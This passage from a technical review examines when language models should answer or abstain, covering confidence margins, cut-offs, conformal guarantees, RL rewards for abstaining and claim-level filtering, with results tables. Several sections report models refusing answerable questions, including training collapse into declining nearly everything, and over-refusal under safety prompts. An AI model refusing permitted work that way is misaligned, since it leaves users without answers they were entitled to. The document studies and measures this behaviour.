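A model that chooses whether to answer also applies a threshold, and it may use its own information badly. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined that choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones that nobody can answer. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that lacks the answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing a document needed to work it out.

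Before a model writes its first word, it gives every token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". A margin of zero or more suggests that the model will answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUC of 0.811, so it carried useful information about which questions the models could answer. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The averages for each benchmark show that a cut-off of zero errs in different directions on different benchmarks.

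| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

In some cases the cut-off is clearly in the wrong place. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of the answerable questions and answered under 2% of the unanswerable ones. If its margins for the two groups follow normal distributions with equal variance, a better cut-off would raise the share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 62% to about 79%. But across all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the same calculation gives an average gain of only about two percentage points. A much larger improvement requires a better way to read the model's internal signals.

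To find where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to selected components of each model. They trained the gates to make the margin higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. The components whose gates resisted make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Components that favor answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

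Amplifying either group of components had much the same effect as moving a threshold. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favor answering, by up to three times, the models declined 21% of answerable questions instead of 32%, but answered 42% of unanswerable ones instead of 30%. Amplifying the other group had roughly the opposite effect.

They then trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of these components, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

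| | Model's own margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 30% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.782 | 0.864 |

The classifier raised the share of right decisions by 12.2 points and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. About four-fifths of the gain in right decisions came from declining fewer answerable questions. The models would still have answered a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

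A simple linear formula on the same contributions gained 10.6 points, while a classifier on an equal number of randomly chosen components gained almost nothing. These components therefore contain useful information, some of which is lost when the model adds them into a single margin. A developer may be able to recover it without locating the circuit, since an earlier method that reads the full activations made 79% of decisions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUC of only 0.53, so a score that detects wrong answers well can be nearly useless for questions with no answer.

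The evidence about larger models is limited. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the share of right decisions on two further benchmarks rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. They did not test any of the leading commercial models, which may use their own signals better or have a different threshold. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Like the "false refusals" in *HalluLens*, its false abstentions may include some that were warranted.

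### From a score to a cut-off

Whichever score the developer picks, the procedure for setting the cut-off is the same.

1. Fix the model, its instructions and the method of scoring.
2. Collect drafts for a sample of users' questions, and grade them.
3. Find how often drafts with each score are right, and set the cut-off where that share falls to L/(1 + L).
4. Check the result on fresh questions.

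Suppose L is 3, so that a draft must be at least 75% likely to be right, and the developer has graded 1,000 drafts.

| Score | Drafts | Right | Share right | Right minus 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 300 | 285 | 95% | +240 |
| 80–89 | 250 | 205 | 82% | +70 |
| 70–79 | 200 | 136 | 68% | −56 |
| Below 70 | 250 | 74 | 30% | −454 |

The cut-off should be 80, which gives 490 correct answers and 60 false ones. Someone who treated the score as a probability would have set it at 75 and let through drafts that were right only about 68% of the time.

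The fresh questions are necessary because the developer picked the cut-off that looked best on one sample, and part of its success there will be luck. If the developer adjusts the cut-off after seeing the new results, that sample is no longer fresh.

Terven and colleagues used 500 held-out questions to fit a smooth curve that turns each P(True) score into a probability, instead of grouping scores into bands. They tested cut-offs of 65% and 85%, which correspond to an L of about 1.9 and 5.7. Averaged over the two cut-offs, 71% of answers to new trivia questions passed before this correction, and 36% of those were wrong. After it, 20% passed, and 23% of those were wrong. The AUC stayed at 0.779 because the correction keeps the answers in the same order.

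At the 85% cut-off, the corrected score let through only two of 2,000 answers. Terven and colleagues got much better results by training a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 questions. At the same cut-off, the trained copy let through 21% of answers, and 11% of those were wrong.

The selector did not transfer well to a second set of questions. With the 85% cut-off unchanged, 34% of the answers it let through were wrong, and at both cut-offs it scored worse than abstaining on every question. The automatic grader had marked some right answers as wrong, but correcting a sample of the grades by hand did not show that the selector was better than always abstaining.

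### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention is a way of choosing a cut-off that comes with a guarantee about future errors. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to language models. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to give a false answer to at most 5% of questions. With n held-out questions, the standard rule is to make the cut-off stricter until

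(false answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 5%.

With 999 questions, this allows 49 false answers. The added 1 counts the next question as a false answer. The chance of a false answer to the next question is then at most 5%, averaged over the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn.

This guarantee limits false answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines to answer. If the limit is 5% and the assistant answers only half the questions, up to 10% of its answers can be false. The guarantee does not limit needless refusals.

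Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about how often an answer is right when they get one. Their method first fixes the share of questions the assistant will attempt, then uses Bayes' rule:

share of answers that are right ≥ (share of correct drafts that pass × share of drafts that are correct) / share attempted.

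If 70% of drafts are correct, at least 80% of the correct drafts pass the cut-off, and the assistant attempts 60% of questions, then at least 93% of its answers should be right. This calculation uses the share of correct drafts in the calibration sample as if it were exact, so the bound is only approximate when the sample is small.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) limit the error rate among the answers the model gives. For each candidate cut-off, they count the answers that pass and the errors among them, then calculate the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with those counts. They choose the most lenient cut-off whose upper bound meets the target. If none does, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

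One study tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score. With a target error rate of 5% on trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 62% of them. For Vicuna-7B, the method found no acceptable cut-off in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. A cut-off that only just meets the target may have done so by luck. On a set of commonsense questions, Vicuna-13B met the 5% target in 14 splits, but its error rate on the test questions in those splits averaged 5.5%.

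All three guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration questions and future questions come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. The assumption fails if users start asking about new subjects or the developer updates the model. The guarantees also depend on how answers are graded. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so their guarantee is about similarity, which isn't always the same as truth.

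A target error rate is an average over all the answers given, so it doesn't replace L. A developer can use L to choose the cut-off, then apply Dong and Shinnou's upper bound to fresh questions to state how many of the answers might be false.

### How many answers a claim needs

Suppose the assistant gives n answers to fresh questions and all of them are right. If its true error rate were 2%, the probability of seeing no errors would be 0.98ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the developer needs that probability to be at most 5%:

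n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) = 148.3.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2% takes 149 answers without an error. One error raises the number to 236, and two raise it to 313. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The 149 counts only questions the assistant answers, so if it attempts 30% of questions, the developer needs about 500 questions. The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the cut-off beforehand. Trying 20 cut-offs on the same data gives 20 chances for one to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk of a wrong claim by the number of cut-offs, which here raises the requirement from 149 answers to 297. In their experiments, they skip the division and rely on the error rate falling almost steadily as the cut-off gets stricter.

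### Separate cut-offs by subject

Discrimination varies by subject in newer models too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each, across six subject areas. GPT-5.4's AUC was 0.82 in its best area and 0.54 in its worst, where its confidence was almost useless for deciding what to withhold. Claude Opus 4.7's AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.85. Some of this variation is noise. If a model gets 25 of 250 questions in an area wrong, a measured AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.1.

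Setting a separate cut-off for each subject leaves little data for each one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 graded questions, spread evenly over 20 subjects, and the assistant attempts 60% of them. That leaves 30 answers per subject. Even if all 30 are right, the true error rate for that subject could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 2% in each subject would take at least 2,980 answers in total, with no errors.

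If subjects differ only in how much harm an error does, the developer doesn't need to divide the data by subject. A single calibration turns scores into probabilities, which the assistant can compare with a threshold of 50% for football results and 90% for drug doses. The developer needs to calibrate a subject separately only if the same score corresponds to a different chance of being right in that subject, for instance if drafts scored 80–89 are right 82% of the time overall but only 60% in law.

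For a subject with few graded questions, it is sensible to start from the overall calibration and adjust it partly towards the subject's own results, going further as more data accumulate. If errors in that subject are very harmful, a stricter cut-off is safer until the developer has graded more answers, although it will cause more needless refusals. In a subject where the score hardly separates right drafts from wrong ones, the assistant should answer every question if its overall accuracy there is above L/(1 + L), and none otherwise, until the developer finds a better score.

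## Changing the model's own willingness to answer

A developer can also change how readily the model itself answers by altering its instructions, activations or training, whereas a cut-off applied to finished drafts leaves the model unchanged. Much of this work tries to undo the model's tendency to guess, which the usual tests and training methods reward.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best way to raise the expected score on such a test:

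1. The question has a finite number of possible answers, and at least one of them is right. The answers' probabilities of being right therefore add up to at least 1.
2. At least one answer must then have a probability above zero.
3. The expected score from giving that answer equals its probability, whereas abstaining always scores zero.

Right-or-wrong scoring has a penalty ratio, L, of 0, so a false assertion loses no points. A person who guesses a stranger's birthday at random can therefore expect 1/365 of a point.

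Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score below a false answer.

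Benchmark scores affect how models behave because developers use the scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which model to release. A change that makes a model abstain more will usually look like a decline in performance.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score errors, which they call an open rubric. To see whether this would change which improvements developers adopt, they tried a simple consistency check on four models. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

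The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions when the prompt did not mention a penalty. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score at L = 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 2, 21 |
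| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 7, 14 |

With Gemini, the check prevented about two false answers for each correct answer lost, and with the other models it prevented more. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check in every case.

When the prompt stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score at all four values of L (0, 1, 3 and 9). Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9. The improvement at L = 0 is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues used a different check there. The prompt told the model never to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

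A stated penalty can also show whether a cautious model's abstentions are needless. With no penalty mentioned, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt said that only correct answers would count, it answered almost every question, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right. If GPT-5-mini kept its earlier answers, only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so the great majority of its abstentions had been warranted.

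Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests are more like real use than tests that state a threshold, since users rarely state one. A model could learn to respect a stated penalty and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't mention one.

### Instructions

The simplest instruction tells the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, without specifying how sure it has to be. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed prompt in *I-CALM*. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, and states payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), which is more than 0.4 only if p is above 70%. This threshold corresponds to an L of about 2.3.

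They tried the prompt on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, and then made the model answer the questions it had declined. The table below gives the results for GPT-5 mini per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates. The last column applies the announced payoffs to every method.

| | Correct | False | Abstained | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 | −52 |
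| "I don't know" instruction | 226 | 64 | 710 | 446 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 338 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 436 | 374 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |

I-CALM greatly reduced false answers, but GPT-5 mini still answered more often than the payoffs justified and would have scored higher by abstaining every time. A cut-off on the model's stated confidence, set to allow the same number of answers, did slightly better than I-CALM.

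Zong and colleagues compare the methods by a form of Youden's index, which does not include the payoffs. Of the three methods that encourage abstention, the simple instruction ranks last on this index but first when the methods are scored by the payoffs. I-CALM scored 28.7% better on the index than the best alternative with the same coverage, averaged over three models.

The two prompts differed mainly in the threshold they produced. For GPT-5 mini, the published rates imply a d' of about 1.1 with the simple instruction and 1.2 with I-CALM, while the threshold, c, was about 0.6 with the simple instruction and −0.3 with I-CALM.

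The same wording can affect models very differently. Given the simple instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters 0.2%. A developer who changes the model behind an assistant should therefore measure again how often it abstains, even if the prompt stays the same.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern in safety refusals. They gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, some of which stressed refusing and others answering or asking for clarification. They measured each model's threshold for refusing and its discrimination, meaning how well it told unsafe requests from safe ones. For each measure they calculated partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside variation due to other factors. The kind of prompt had a value of 0.286 for the threshold but only 0.080 for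 discrimination, which depended far more on the model (0.914). All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering. More explicit prompts also made the models more inclined to refuse, but didn't reliably improve discrimination.

Under each prompt, the study tested each of the ten open models on 850 requests, but tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. If half of 30 requests were unsafe, one different reply would change the hit rate by almost 7 percentage points. The finding is therefore much better supported for the open models. It may not apply to abstention, where the model has to assess its own knowledge rather than the user's request.

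### Steering and distillation

A developer with access to a model's weights can move its threshold more directly. Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a test of 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in a given physical situation. A humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one, so a model can't get both questions right just by knowing what a humidifier does. A fixed rule calculates how much each action would help or harm. The researchers can estimate a model's discrimination from how steeply its share of "yes" answers rises with the benefit, and its threshold from the point where that share passes one half.

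They measured 44 open models. For 21 of them the threshold was well determined, and 18 of the 21 were too reluctant to act.

Steering can change the threshold by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it works. Dong and colleagues derived the pattern from the difference between each model's "yes" and "no" answers. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, Mistral-Small-24B called one on 37% of examples without steering and 55% with it. Its criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by 3 points. Dong and colleagues had picked steering strengths that kept d', the measure of discrimination, within 25% of its original value, so this experiment alone can't show that steering leaves discrimination unchanged.

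Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, a form of distillation, so that the new threshold became part of the weights. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table gives discrimination and threshold on FlipAct questions that the models hadn't seen. Both are in the test's own units rather than d' and c, but a positive threshold again means caution.

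| | Discrimination: before, distilled, trained on answers | Threshold: before, distilled, trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55, 1.09 | 2.33, −2.11, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73, 1.22 | 1.88, 0.86, 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, 0.35, 1.56 | 2.17, 0.30, −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, 0.42, 1.16 | above 3, 0.19, 0.08 |

Distillation moved every threshold but produced no statistically significant change in discrimination, although the data couldn't rule out a real change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Training on the correct answers changed both thresholds and discrimination, and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for distillation.

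The shift in threshold carried over to six other benchmarks, but the improvement in discrimination did not. As signal detection theory predicts, moving the threshold towards action helped models that were too cautious on a benchmark and usually hurt those that were too ready to act. Mistral lost about 10 points on one test.

Part of the shift was only a greater tendency to say "yes". Most of the shift on FlipAct reversed when the question was whether using the tool would be a mistake. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. This is also indirect evidence about abstention, because deciding whether to use a humidifier is different from deciding whether one knows a date.

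Training a model on correct answers can make its discrimination worse on other material. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 examples to a model's training data, each a news text correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it tended to mistake human chat messages for AI ones and vice versa.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

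Developers first tried to teach abstention by example. In R-Tuning, the developer finds questions that the model gets wrong, replaces their answers in the training data with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the edited answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version that samples 256 answers from the model for each question and replaces the training answer only if all 256 are wrong.

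They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the right answer to every question, and with two forms of reinforcement learning. This table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with no documents for the model to consult.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
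| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Separate reward for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made false answers more common, probably because it trained the model to produce facts it had not already learned. R-Tuning avoided about 20 false answers per 100 questions but lost 12 correct ones. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward for abstaining avoided 33 false answers and lost only one correct one.

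The model trained with R-Tuning did far worse on school mathematics problems, which were not in its training data. It had solved 83.0% of them before training, but afterwards it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained with a separate reward for abstaining solved 84.6%.

Developers have also trained models on pairs of replies in which abstaining is preferred to a false answer. According to *KARL* (2026), recent work has moved towards rewards that a program can calculate, partly because these need fewer human judgments.

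### Rewards for correct, false and missing answers

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the replies that scored above the group's average.

The rewards imply a threshold for answering. If a correct answer earns C, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering has the higher expected reward when

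p > (A − W)/(C − W).

| | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 | r | −1 | (1 + r)/2 |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | τ |

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions that came with retrieved documents. The last two columns follow from their results.

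| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if L is 1 | Score if L is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance. But they measure truthfulness by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which assumes that L is 1. For someone whose L is 3, the reward of 0.5 is better, as expected from the implied threshold.

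*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of r on two small models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| r | Implied threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
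| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Qwen became steadily more cautious as r rose, but training didn't always improve on a simple prompt. When the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, Qwen got 65% of questions right and 27% wrong without further training. Training with r = 0 left wrong answers at 27% and lowered correct answers by nearly 10 points. Only r = 0.3 reduced wrong answers below the untrained level, giving 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

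Terven and colleagues put the required threshold in the prompt and varied it during training, hoping that Qwen3-14B would learn to follow it. They then tested the model on trivia questions at two thresholds absent from training, 65% and 85%. Before training, the model answered 79% of the questions and was wrong on 43% of those. After the best-scoring of four training recipes, it answered 28% and was wrong on 22% of those. However, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share it answered by only 2 percentage points, so the model had become more cautious overall without learning to adjust to the threshold. The differences between the recipes were too inconsistent to establish which was best.

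The separate copy of the model, trained to judge answers, did better. It let through 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, but it had about four times as many training questions.

Terven and colleagues point out one reason a model may fail to learn the threshold. GRPO and similar methods compare each reply only with others in the same group. If every reply in a group is an answer, a correct one earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, whatever τ is, so the penalty affects training only when at least one reply is an abstention. A model that hardly ever abstains therefore gets almost no chance to learn when it should.

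Jha and colleagues encountered this problem on competition mathematics. Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems before training and on none afterwards. Fine-tuning it first on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" gave the algorithm some abstentions to learn from. That model abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong instead of 34%, but only 35% right instead of 66%.

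### When a model always or never abstains

Rewards that score answers only as right or wrong tend to eliminate abstention. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstentions quickly fell to almost none while accuracy rose, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have seen improvement. The damage was clearest on a set of questions that almost no method could answer. The model got nearly all of them wrong, whereas a model trained with a separate reward for abstaining declined 84.5% of them.

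The opposite extreme, declining every question, is easiest to reach when the penalty is high. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. If the penalty L for a wrong answer is 9, answering an easy question earns 0.5 points on average and answering a hard one loses 8. The model should answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. But if training changes a general tendency to answer, the hard questions lower it far more than the easy ones raise it.

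*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why the model may then keep declining to answer. The effect of the reward on the tendency to answer is proportional to the chance of answering times the chance of abstaining. When the model answers half the time, that product is 0.25, but when it answers once in 10,000 times, the product is about 0.0001. Developers usually add a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. That pull shrinks by the same factor, so it is weakest when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when it is most needed.

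Training on hard questions can make a model decline questions it could usually answer. Researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting 500 questions it could usually answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer them, it still got 94–97% right. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that those questions had caused the drop.

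The average reward rose as the model collapsed into abstaining, because abstaining on everything scores zero and answering everything had scored below zero. A developer can detect the problem by tracking how many questions the model attempts from a set it could answer before training, and by forcing it to answer some of those it declines. Recovery may take a long time. A larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

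Collapse was likely in this experiment because Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions to encourage it and allowed the first token to be only an answer or a refusal. In Wei and colleagues' tests without documents, Qwen2.5-7B also started with more wrong answers than right ones, but after training it still attempted about a third of the questions in its main test. Che and colleagues suggest that an L of 1 and more favorable training data may explain why models avoid collapse in cases like this.

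Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a rule for predicting collapse. Suppose the reward is r for a correct answer, zero for a wrong one and b for abstaining. The model should keep answering if its overall success rate times r is greater than b. They tested the rule on logic problems, computer code and school mathematics, where the safe option was "I don't know". No run that met the condition collapsed. Some runs that narrowly missed it also avoided collapse, because the model's success rate improved during training before it had stopped answering.

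The results for medical questions fit this rule fairly well. Adding 1 to each of Jha and colleagues' rewards doesn't affect the comparison within a group, and it makes a wrong answer worth 0, a correct one 2 and an abstention 1 + r. Granite was right 47% of the time before training, so answering was worth 0.94 on average. Granite kept answering when an abstention was worth 0.75 (r = −0.25), abstained on 78% of questions when an abstention was worth 1 (r = 0), and abstained on all of them when an abstention was worth 1.3 (r = 0.3). Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, so answering was worth 1.35 on average, and it kept answering even at the highest abstention reward.

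Whether the model collapses therefore depends on its average accuracy, even though the best decision on each question depends on its chance of getting that question right. A model that is right 47% of the time overall may still be 90% sure on many questions, and if it collapses, it declines to answer those too.

The usual version of GRPO can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. It divides each reply's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one reply in a group of eight is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions. The wrong answer is then 2.65 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a correct answer in its place would be 2.65 above it. Che and colleagues show that once answers have become rare, the algorithm behaves as if the penalty were 1 and trains towards a threshold of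 50%. Leaving out the division avoids this.

To reduce the risk of collapse, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest beginning with generous rewards for attempts and cutting them once the model has improved. On a set of logic problems, a model trained this way still attempted the harder, checkable answer in at least 67% of the cases that called for it, compared with at most 47% for models trained on the lower reward throughout. They didn't test the schedule on abstention. A related problem is that models that search for information may learn to refuse because refusing takes less work than searching. To address this, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question and makes it smaller where the model succeeds more often.

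Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the threshold only after release. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, which is measured by the Brier score. Using the Brier score alone would be a mistake, because when the model has less than an even chance of being right, it could score better by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

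With this method, the share of questions the small model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and its accuracy reached 94%, though in a single run. In both cases a probe read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiments don't show whether a model trained this way would state its confidence accurately in words.

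## Partial answers, stated doubt and looking things up

Besides giving or withholding a doubtful draft, an assistant with a usable confidence score can drop the draft's weakest statements, tell the user how sure it is, search for evidence, ask what the user meant, or send the user to a person. These options recover some of the correct answers that a simple confidence threshold would withhold, but each has drawbacks and can go wrong.

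### Dropping doubtful claims

A biography of a minor politician might contain 17 true statements and three false ones. Withholding all of it would lose the 17. Claim-level filtering applies the cut-off to each statement instead:

1. A language model splits the draft into claims, short statements that someone could check one at a time.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence score.
3. The system deletes every claim that scores below the cut-off.
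4. A language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with withholding whole answers. GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 requests for detailed factual text contained 11,705 claims. A claim counted as supported if the available evidence backed it. The numbers in the table are calculated from the published rates.

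| | Supported claims given | Unsupported claims given |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 10,804 | 901 |
| Withhold doubtful answers | 7,236 | 129 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,690 | 133 |
| Make doubtful claims vaguer, or delete them | 10,935 | 150 |

Withholding whole answers removed 772 unsupported claims but lost 3,568 supported ones, a third of the total. Deleting single claims removed almost as many unsupported claims and lost only 114 supported ones.

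In the last row of the table, the system can also make a claim vaguer. If the evidence shows that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the system can keep the place and drop the year. It made about 260 claims vaguer, and roughly 95% of those were supported. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a version with more steps, in which the model writes a series of increasingly vague claims and keeps the most specific one that reaches the cut-off. Huang and colleagues count a vaguer claim as 0.6 of a precise one, but a claim that omits the year doesn't help a user who asked for it.

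Filtering worked this well partly because the scoring method could use the same evidence that determined which claims counted as supported. The deletion results imply a d' of about 3.4. A score with an AUC of 0.8, which is typical for trivia answers from memory, has a d' of about 1.2, and filtering with it would delete far more true claims for the same gain.

### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to choose the cut-off so that a filtered answer is likely to contain no false claims. For each of n graded answers, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. The developer then sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted risk. If future questions resemble the graded ones, the next filtered answer has at least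 a 1 − α chance of containing no false claims.

In a test on GPT-4, the method scored each claim by how many of five further answers repeated it, then deleted low-scoring claims. Deleting about half of the claims in biographies raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions from a search engine, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points.

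An empty answer contains nothing false, so it counts as a success under this guarantee. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) show how much this can hide. They let GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, search Wikipedia up to three times per question and then filtered its answers. The table gives the results for search-engine questions. The last two columns are approximate because they combine two kinds of average.

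| Target | Answers with any claims left | Share of those with no unsupported claim | Supported claims left, per 100 drafted | Unsupported claims left, per 100 drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 76 | 24 |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 55 | 8 |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 32 | 4 |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 10 | 1 |

The 80% target removes about 15 unsupported claims and loses 22 supported ones. Raising the target to 95% removes only 7 more unsupported claims and loses another 45 supported ones. If an unsupported claim does three times as much harm as a supported one does good, the 80% target scores about 30 points per 100 claims and the 95% target about 7. If it does nine times as much harm, even the 95% target scores about zero, so giving no answers would be just as good.

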